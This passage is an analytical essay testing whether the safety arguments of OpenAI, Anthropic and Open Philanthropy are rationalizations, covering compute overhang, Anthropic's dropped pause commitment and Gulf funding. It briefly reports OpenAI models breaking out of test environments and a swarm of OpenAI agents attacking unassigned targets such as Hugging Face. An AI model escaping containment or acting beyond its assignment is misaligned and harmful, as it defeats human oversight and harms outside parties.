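Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic, a rival company where he now works. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

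Some critics consider the grant a grave error, partly because the board dismissed Sam Altman but couldn't prevent his return. They also say the grant gave OpenAI an undeserved reputation for safety. Others think the mistake was losing influence over the board, not buying it, and one defender called the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made.

The dismissal is weak evidence about whether the 2017 decision was sound. The weekend after it, when Altman seemed to be out, the grant looked to some people like a good bet, and a few days later it looked like a failure, although the original reasoning hadn't changed. The foundation had also said that it was buying a small chance of a large effect. If a good grant of this kind fails 90% of the time and a bad one 97% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the grant was bad by less than 1.1. The first two links have held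 up well, since AI advanced quickly and the foundation had correctly identified OpenAI as important when it was still a small non-profit.

The published argument was weaker than the decision may have been, because it left out the harm most likely to decide the result. Karnofsky supplied some of the missing reasoning when Patel asked him about the risk of doing harm. He agreed that, all else being equal, it is bad for AI to advance faster. But he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, and guessed that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He said the grant was a separate question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He also said his foundation tries hard to understand the downsides before making large grants. This is a reasonable defence, though we can't tell from it how much weight anyone gave to acceleration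 in 2017.

Someone who considered that the grant might speed up OpenAI could still have supported it. One participant in the online discussion *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* remembers taking the announcement for an April Fool's joke, because OpenAI seemed clearly harmful and the sum was so large. But they quickly conceded that a board seat could be worth a lot and that $30 million wouldn't speed OpenAI up much. This is a recollection from years later, but it suggests that the conclusion wasn't unreasonable, even though the argument for the grant left out this harm.

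The omission is also weak evidence of motivated reasoning. People who wanted to fund their friends' work might well overlook its danger, but an unbiased funder could easily have published the same page. OpenAI's staff reviewed the foundation's account before publication, and a funder starting a partnership has an obvious reason not to announce that its new partner might help cause a catastrophe.

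A better test would compare how hard the foundation looked for harm when it had close ties to a grantee and when it had none. The employee's reply to Zhang's critique suggests that at least some staff were looking. If the internal files showed a much weaker search for OpenAI than for grantees without close ties, that would be evidence of bias. Outsiders can't make the comparison because the files are private and the foundation has removed most of the disclosures that would show which grants went to friends.

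## OpenAI's argument that building sooner is safer

OpenAI has published its reasons for building advanced AI several times since 2023, so outsiders can check whether its conclusion changed when one of those reasons weakened. That reason concerned a "compute overhang", which is computing power that developers could use to build more powerful AI but haven't used yet.

In February 2023, Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out OpenAI's thinking on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. AGI might arrive soon or much later, and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to far more powerful successors might be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, according to a passage that readers quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the web forum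 LessWrong. They expected that an early arrival would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would make "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely. A slow takeoff would leave more time to learn from working systems how to make AI safe. This argument is only about safety and doesn't count the lives that earlier AI might save.

### How a delay could produce a jump

Suppose the computing power available to AI developers grows fourfold a year, and a law forbids them to use more than they have today. Chip factories keep running, so when the law lapses after two years, developers can use 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as the day before. The table compares this with having no law, and with a law that also slows chip production because AI developers have stopped buying chips.

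| Computing power in use | No limit | Two-year limit, chip supply still grows fourfold a year | Two-year limit, chip supply only doubles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| After two years, limit just lifted | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| After three years | 64 | 64 | 8 |

In the middle case, the limit takes away time researchers could have spent studying the systems in between, without delaying a dangerous system that needs 16 units of computing power. Real developers wouldn't catch up in a day, because training a much bigger model takes months, but OpenAI's worry makes sense on these numbers.

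In the right-hand case, the jump is only twofold, and developers stay 18 months behind where they would have been. If each extra year of preparation cuts existential risk by 1 percentage point and a sudden takeoff adds 10 percentage points, this limit is worth having unless it raises the chance of a sudden takeoff by more than 15 percentage points. The case for building sooner therefore depends heavily on chips piling up even when AI developers can't use them. Altman's passage contains no figures for any of this.

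A sixteenfold jump may also be too small to cause a sudden takeoff. The best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training AI that could readily do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. That gap is between six and seven fourfold steps, and a two-year limit would store up two of them. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year during the limit, the jump would be 144-fold, a little over half of those steps.

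One LessWrong commenter doubted that building early means a small overhang. In 2023 developers could have spent far more on computing than they did. If a company makes a breakthrough while using 1% of the chips it could get, it can immediately use a hundred times as many. Another commenter thought Altman was thinking of something like a ten-year delay, after which AGI might run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop. Both can be right, because the overhang shrinks as developers use more of the existing chips and grows as manufacturers make new ones.

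### The plan for more chips

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded the next day in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He doubted the figure and predicted that Altman would not raise it, but pointed out that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

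Lovely argued that the plan removed the premise Altman's safety case depended on. If training the first AGI takes nearly all the computing power anyone can supply, its developers can't quickly train something much larger. Making chips abundant removes that limit, and it speeds up AI development without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of AI. Lovely gave OpenAI credit for publishing its reasoning and invited Altman to say so if he had changed his mind.

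In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with several partners to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. During 2025 it secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of the reported $7 trillion. These deals also differ in kind from the $7 trillion plan, because data centres can run on chips that manufacturers would have made anyway, though orders this large encourage those manufacturers to expand.

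Some readers distrusted Altman's argument before the chip talks became public. One LessWrong commenter wouldn't have been surprised if it was "a post-hoc rationalization of the thing Sam wanted to do anyway". The commenter mentioned the profit motive and thought releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made coordination harder. Someone later asked in reply why a person worried about an overhang would speed up chip production. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had described postponing GPT-4 to reduce acceleration. That delay is evidence of caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that building sooner is safer.

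### Whether the two positions can be reconciled

Altman's defenders can say that early investment makes growth smoother. On the 2023 argument, chips are dangerous only if they pile up unused, and a developer that uses each new chip as it arrives gets steady growth. Suppose there are 100 units of computing power and a developer uses one, leaving room for a hundredfold jump. If investment raises the stock to 400 and the developer's use to 100, only a fourfold jump is left. So Lovely was too quick to assume that more chips must mean more overhang. But the defenders would need to show that use will keep growing faster than the stock as AGI approaches.

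OpenAI's chips are busy. In September 2026 the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But a busy chip can still be part of an overhang if its owner can switch it to another task. A company that trains its best model on a tenth of its chips and serves customers with the rest could make the training run ten times larger if it stopped serving customers.

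OpenAI has already shown that it can redirect its resources. In August 2026 it paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, a September article in The Next Web on OpenAI's own figures, said the compute "moved rather than stopped". By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. Chips are now used to run these agents as well as to train models, so suddenly switching chips back to capabilities work could speed up both research and training. People are still a bottleneck, since more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

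Another defence is that chips are not the main bottleneck. If electricity is scarcer, for example, extra chips can't cause a sudden takeoff. But then chips stored up during a delay can't cause one either, so this defence of the chip plan gives up the 2023 argument. If the missing ingredient is an idea, extra chips make things worse, because whoever has the idea can apply it to all those chips. Defending both positions would require a bottleneck that eases during a delay but still holds during a rush to build chips.

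OpenAI may also have changed its mind for good reasons. It might have concluded that rivals would build the chips anyway, so its own effect on the overhang would be small. It might also want the chips for safety work. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the August pause, says OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. At that rate, out of every 120 new chips, 100 would run AI and 20 would monitor it, so safety alone doesn't explain most of the purchase. To show an honest change of mind, OpenAI would need to say when it happened, what evidence prompted it, and whether it still thinks an early arrival is safer.

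### The reasons OpenAI has given since

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn or revised the overhang argument, but it has offered other reasons for building. Later in 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop the creation of AI far beyond human ability would itself be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it falls every year, more developers keep joining in, and stopping them all would take something like global surveillance. In 2026, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* described the safer future as one in which power is widely distributed.

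In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist called defence against other AI the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, and he didn't mention an overhang (Pachocki, September 2026). He wrote that OpenAI began seeking far more computing power around 2017 because its researchers believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. That was about six years before Altman published the overhang argument, so that argument can't have been the original motive. But people sometimes find a sound reason late, and Altman never presented this one as the only reason.

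Under the premise-removal test, once OpenAI set out to make chips plentiful, it should have either become less confident that sooner is safer or explained why plentiful chips no longer mattered. It seems to have published no sign of either at the time. This suggests that the overhang argument had little influence on its decisions. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because Altman also argued that an early arrival would make coordination easier, and he claimed to speak for many of his colleagues, not all of them.

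OpenAI's enthusiasm for speed fell in 2026, but for other reasons. After its models had broken out of test environments, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Three days later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to putting safety requirements ahead of capability growth if it couldn't have both. Neither piece mentions the overhang.

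Altman had allowed for this in 2023, when he wrote that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared such promises to ExxonMobil pledging to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The 2026 pause is some evidence that OpenAI meant it. Liu reported that OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. If computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows only about 5% in two weeks, so a pause that short creates almost no overhang.

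Pausing was also awkward for a company under commercial pressure. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter, and some investors were disappointed with its revenue growth. But slowing down deserves as much suspicion as hurrying. Some online commenters quoted by Liu wondered whether the pause was marketing, or whether labs would start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs. Pausing can also free scarce chips for paying customers, and outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart.

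### The proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future.

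They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. They argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

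Those gaps matter more if the overhang argument is right. If AI were held at a fixed level while data centres kept growing, a sixteenfold jump would be available after two years, as the middle column of the table shows. Companies could take it as four separate doublings and test their safeguards after each, but only if somebody could stop them from taking all four at once. A company outside the agreement could use its chips whenever it liked. The 2023 essay had the same difficulty, because it suggested that leading developers might agree to slow growth in the computing power they used for new models, which would leave chips idle unless production slowed too. Altman's proposal therefore needs a way to deal with the chips companies hold back, unless he no longer believes the overhang argument, in which case OpenAI has lost one of the two advantages he claimed for an early arrival.

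## Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also builds AI that it considers dangerous, but it gives a different reason. It says that if it stopped, less careful companies would lead the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the plan a "Race to the Top". Anthropic builds carefully and publishes its safety methods, and competition for staff and customers is meant to push other companies to match it. For example, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

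Written as an inequality, the argument is that Anthropic should stay at the frontier if

influence × safety advantage > risk from a faster race.

Influence is the chance that how the arrival of powerful AI turns out depends on how the company in Anthropic's position behaves. The safety advantage is how many percentage points lower existential risk would be, if it does, with Anthropic in that position than with whoever would replace it. The right-hand side is the existential risk Anthropic adds by speeding everyone up. Amodei accepts that this isn't zero, because being ahead "also accelerates the field".

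Suppose that Anthropic has 20% influence and a safety advantage of 5 points, so that staying at the frontier reduces risk by 1 point. If each year of lost preparation adds 1 point of risk, as in the calculation for the OpenAI grant, staying is right as long as Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by less than a year. If the influence and the safety advantage are each really half as large, the limit falls to three months. These numbers are invented, and Amodei's essay argues for the strategy in words rather than numbers.

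| Term | Who estimates it | What would show that the estimate favours staying too much |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Anthropic, from cases in which rivals copied it | Rivals would have adopted the same practices anyway, or they drop them once they become expensive |
| Safety advantage | Anthropic, from what it can see of its competitors | Outsiders with equal access to each company find that rivals are just as careful |
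| Risk from a faster race | Anthropic, which accepts that there is some | Rivals bring their own training forward in response to Anthropic's releases |

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. It published a safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). But imitation also shrinks Anthropic's safety advantage over the rivals that would replace it if it left the frontier. Past influence is a reason to stay only if rivals would weaken their safeguards without Anthropic, or if they still have something to learn from it.

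Comparing leadership only with closing down would leave out a third option, following the leaders at a distance, which may be the best. In a footnote, Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If leading gives Anthropic 20% influence and staying six months behind gives it 15%, leading is worth only 0.25 points more than following. Leading then stops being worthwhile if it brings dangerous AI forward by three months more than following would.

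### The Gulf memo

In July 2025, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The message leaked, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal. The American Bazaar noted that Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money.

Amodei conceded that investment from the Middle East would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that the region had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He also thought it would be difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

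Open Philanthropy left the possible harm out of its published case for funding OpenAI, whereas Amodei named a harm and said he wasn't thrilled about it. He was writing to colleagues, so his message is probably better evidence of his reasoning than a press release, although a chief executive also has to win over staff.

The quoted passages assume that Anthropic should stay at the frontier and consider only what that requires. Suppose that staying lowers existential risk by a net 0.5 percentage points, and that Gulf money raises the chance of staying from 60% to 80%. The money then lowers expected risk by 0.1 points, and Anthropic should refuse it if strengthening authoritarian governments does more harm than that. If other investors would have supplied half of the money anyway, the break-even point might be nearer 0.05. The only figure in these passages is the size of the region's capital,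 which measures neither the benefit of taking the money nor the harm.

Amodei had previously argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. One reversal test is whether he would have accepted the same reasoning from a rival that took Gulf money to overtake Anthropic. He could reasonably say that it depends on the deal, because a shareholder without votes has much less power over AI than a government that hosts the data centres. But "we need it to stay on the frontier" would justify either deal, so some other consideration has to determine which deals are acceptable.

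### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set danger thresholds for its models, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic had to have specific safeguards in place before a model crossed each threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

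Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Date | What Anthropic undertook to do | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if it can't put the required safeguards in place | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
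| October 2024 | The same | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Keep its existing safeguards, publish safety goals and report on risks | It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| April 2026 | The same | It may also consider pausing in other cases |

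The escape clause in the second row already made the commitment conditional before the rewrite. But Williams and Freund point out that the starting point changed. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Neither of the new conditions covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic worries about most. The condition about competitors is also hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about each one. If Anthropic has four close competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each, it has a 41% chance of getting it about all four.

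Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen. It also said that governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards in the old policy. As an example, it cited a RAND report's finding that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

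Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave his own reasons for it. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do that alone. So Anthropic dropped the commitment partly because it might soon have had to keep it. That looks bad, but a badly designed rule does the most damage when it starts to bind.

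### A reason not to find danger

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. A declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so employees had a reason to hope the evidence would be insufficient.

This is an unusually direct admission that motivated reasoning could affect a safety decision, and the evidence was unclear enough to allow it. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. An employee who wanted to avoid a pause could honestly say that nobody had shown the models had crossed the threshold.

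In these doubtful cases, Anthropic put the safeguards in place anyway. This was feasible in May 2025, when the required safeguards were mainly filters to block help with weapons and better security for its models, but at the next level the same caution might have required it to stop.

Removing the penalty should make it easier to report danger honestly, but Anthropic could also have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have kept the commitment to pause while taking the decision away from the people a pause would hurt. Anthropic can reply that no well-established organisation does such work, and that outsiders would face the same ambiguous tests. Those are good reasons to start slowly, but they don't show that Anthropic had to drop the commitment to fix the bad incentive.

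Some of the incentive remains, because the commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic defines the term. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of progress.

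The July revision settled that AI tools don't cross Anthropic's threshold if they only prevent a slowdown. Suppose the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold a year, so that doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth. Tools that keep growth at ninefold when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold don't qualify, even though they double the pace compared with what it would have been.

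Anthropic's reason for the revision is sensible, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration rather than a steady pace. But Anthropic wrote the revision, and it makes Anthropic less likely to have to delay. Whether that matters depends on whether Anthropic would have adopted the same definition if it had made a delay more likely.

### Broken promises and real constraints

Some critics of the rewrite said Anthropic had broken a promise. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Another said people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such complaints, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He wished the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral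 commitment.

Critics also pointed out that Amodei and Karnofsky had a financial interest in Anthropic's growth, Karnofsky's through his wife, Daniela Amodei. The timing test gives Karnofsky some support. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic, and the proposal published then already suggested an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead. But his wife had co-founded Anthropic by then, so we can't tell what he would have thought without a stake in the company.

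Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving only their own views, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. After looking more closely, they viewed it more favourably. Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and promised a serious effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost. It would also publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally, and explain why it was going ahead.

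They compared three options for a company that couldn't meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, keep the commitment but use the escape clause, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option because using the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

That temptation remains under the new policy, because Anthropic can still justify a risky model on the grounds that other companies' models are risky too. But if that reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. The company must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. The policy requires outside review of the report only in some cases.

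Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If the chance of a pause was only 10% under the old policy and is 5% now, the world has lost little. But an engineer who joined Anthropic because they believed the chance was 90% has lost almost all of that reason for joining. And if the commitment was never worth much, Anthropic deserved little credit for making it.

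### Asking the law to slow everyone down

If competitors are the reason Anthropic can't pause, it should want rules that slow the competitors too. Williams and Freund made this point in March 2026, when they thought the company was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own argument required. Whether a company supports such rules is a useful test for rationalization, because someone who only wanted an excuse to carry on might cite careless rivals while quietly opposing any law that would restrain them.

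In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies across the industry must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and seeking agreement with China on AI safety while keeping export controls.

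Dario Amodei thought the 2023 campaign for a pause was premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports his argument that the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. According to Ball, two developments changed his mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the internet.

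An unbiased person could have changed their mind for those reasons, both of which arose after 2023. The timing also fits less flattering explanations. The essay appeared a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei may have wanted to answer the criticism. But by then more than 1,000 AI workers had also petitioned the US government about the risks, so he had other reasons to write about them that month.

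In November, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. One suggested limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At the earlier rate of 1 point a year, a single 90-day wait would cut existential risk by about 0.25 points if every company obeyed and used the time well. That equals Anthropic's whole contribution in the version of the calculation with both estimates halved, so on numbers like these, changing the law could matter more than staying at the frontier.

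A legally required slowdown can also benefit the company that is ahead. If every company has to wait equally long at the same stage, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei refers to Anthropic's "commercial lead" in the November essay. He acknowledged in September that critics had accused the company of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. A reversal test would be whether he would support the same law if Anthropic were in third place. He opposed a pause in 2023, when the company was newer and smaller, which is consistent with self-interest but also with a belief that the models weren't yet dangerous.

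Karnofsky had offered an innocent reason for a leading company to propose a slowdown. The proposal is most credible coming from the company in front, because nobody can dismiss it as an excuse for losing. So both explanations predict that Anthropic would propose a slowdown while it was ahead.

White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the September call, while policymakers were divided. The developers' support counts slightly against Anthropic's estimate of its safety advantage, because it matters less which company leads if Anthropic's likely replacements also want to slow down. But this support is weak evidence, since a company that expects no law to pass risks little by supporting one.

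### Acts that cost Anthropic something

Anthropic's past sacrifices are a better sign of what it would do. In March 2026 the Pentagon officially labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei confirmed the designation. Such a label threatens a company's business with the military and its contractors.

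If Anthropic always did whatever kept it at the frontier, it would have given way in the dispute, because losing a customer as large and powerful as the US government makes it harder to stay there. Its refusal is therefore evidence that Anthropic doesn't use the frontier argument to excuse everything.

Anthropic may have lost less on balance than it seems. Amodei says responsible practices help the company recruit and sometimes attract customers, so a public fight with the Pentagon could have brought in some employees and customers. Anthropic also may not have expected the government to go so far. And refusing certain military uses is different from delaying a model, which could lose the company its lead, so the dispute is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a long pause.

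A training delay is more direct evidence of whether Anthropic would put safety ahead of its position. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed one in November. Amodei also wrote that at many points Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission. If those chunks were large, Anthropic has already put safety ahead of its position without a law requiring it. But to judge this, outsiders would need to know how long each delay lasted, what Anthropic would have trained in that time, and whether technical problems would have caused the delay anyway.

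Voluntary delays also somewhat weaken the case for dropping the commitment to pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company would "change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. If Anthropic can give up substantial parts of its lead and still have enough influence to make staying at the frontier worthwhile, it can probably accept some binding commitments too. It might answer that short delays of its own choosing set it back much less than an open-ended pause at a time it can't choose, but that would be a reason to promise short delays.

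### How a safety advantage can disappear

Critics see a pattern in the Gulf money and the dropped commitment. Both times, Anthropic gave up a restriction on the grounds that it had to keep up with less careful competitors. One critic of the rewrite objected that a careful developer stops being careful if it matches a careless one's speed by doing what the careless one does.

The inequality shows how a series of such decisions could go wrong. In the earlier example, Anthropic has 20% influence and a 5-point safety advantage, which together are worth 1 point. Suppose it then loosens three restrictions, and each time its influence grows by a tenth while its safety advantage shrinks by a fifth.

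| | Influence | Safety advantage | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5 points | 1.00 points |
| After one loosening | 22% | 4 points | 0.88 points |
| After two | 24.2% | 3.2 points | 0.77 points |
| After three | 26.6% | 2.56 points | 0.68 points |

Someone who looks only at influence will think each decision was right, even though staying at the frontier is now worth about a third less. An honest analysis has to estimate the loss of safety from each decision and use the advantage's current value, not its value when the company began.

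We don't know that this has happened to Anthropic. It kept its existing safeguards in February, and investment from the Gulf doesn't by itself make a model less safe. Its policy could have become weaker on paper while its practice improved. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both of gambling with lives, which suggests that at least one person with inside knowledge saw no decisive difference between them. But people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of employees, and many who think Anthropic is safer have stayed.

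Other companies use the same argument, including OpenAI, whose chief scientist gave it as the reason for seeking more computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic can't each be safer than the other. Both could be safer than some third company, and both might then be right to stay, but each would need to show that its departure would help the third company rather than the other careful one. If Anthropic left and OpenAI took over its customers and staff, Anthropic's argument would depend on its being safer than OpenAI.

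### What would have made the argument say "stop"

Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, and that he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That commitment depends on a change of belief, but it doesn't identify an observation that would cause one, and the people who would have to change their minds have strong reasons not to.

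Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't necessarily favour stopping. Suppose new evidence doubles every estimate of risk. Anthropic's safety advantage goes from 5 points to 10, and each year of lost preparation adds 2 points instead of 1. Both sides of the inequality have doubled, so the conclusion is the same. A frightening incident at OpenAI can even strengthen the case for staying, because it makes the likely replacement look worse. Amodei could therefore warn of a catastrophe within a year and keep building without contradicting himself. It also follows that his warnings are very weak evidence of whether he would ever stop.

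Comparisons involving Anthropic's rivals could reverse the conclusion. Independent evaluators might find that Anthropic's models are no safer than those of its nearest rivals, or that rivals stop copying its practices once they become expensive. Rivals' internal documents might show that they started training earlier because of Claude. Any of these findings could push a term past its break-even value before anything terrible happened, and Anthropic could say in advance which results would be enough.

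The commitments in Anthropic's policy come closest to a test of whether its argument for staying at the frontier is a rationalization. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it has to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Refusing to delay under those conditions would be good evidence that the argument was an excuse. But Anthropic decides whether its lead is clear, and in a close race those conditions may never arise.

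Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, even without a prior commitment to do so. He has a private document describing what those circumstances might be, and has said he may turn it into a public piece. He thinks the circumstances are hard to define because they depend on the political environment and on who would find the evidence convincing. If he published even a rough list before the next alarming incident, outsiders could check Anthropic's response against it.

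## Taking a job or a fortune from an AI company

People who work at frontier AI companies use an individual version of Anthropic's argument. They argue that a person who worries about AI does more good inside the company than whoever it would otherwise hire, and can give the earnings away. The argument invites suspicion because it supports taking well-paid, prestigious jobs that many people would want anyway.

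### What one employee adds

Suppose a company offers a job to a safety researcher whose work there would cut existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points, saving 8,000 lives in expectation. Safer models are also more useful and sell better, so her work would bring dangerous AI forward by 30 minutes. If losing a year of preparation adds 1 percentage point of risk, as in the earlier calculations, losing 30 minutes would cause about 4,600 deaths in expectation. She also has a one-in-10,000 chance of changing a company decision in a way that cuts risk by 0.01 points, which would save 80 lives in expectation. Finally, she would give away $1 million, enough to save 200 lives at $5,000 each.

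If she turned the job down, somebody else would do much of the same work, with the same side effects. The value of her taking it is therefore

(1 − share the next hire would do) × (safety work − speeding-up) + influence + donations.

This assumes that the next hire wouldn't challenge the company's decisions or give anything away.

| Lives in expectation | Nobody else would do the work | The next hire would do 90% of it |
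|---|---|---|
| Safety work | +8,000 | +800 |
| Speeding-up | −4,600 | −460 |
| Influence | +80 | +80 |
| Donations | +200 | +200 |
| Total | +3,680 | +620 |
| Speeding-up that would bring the total to zero | 54 minutes | 71 minutes |

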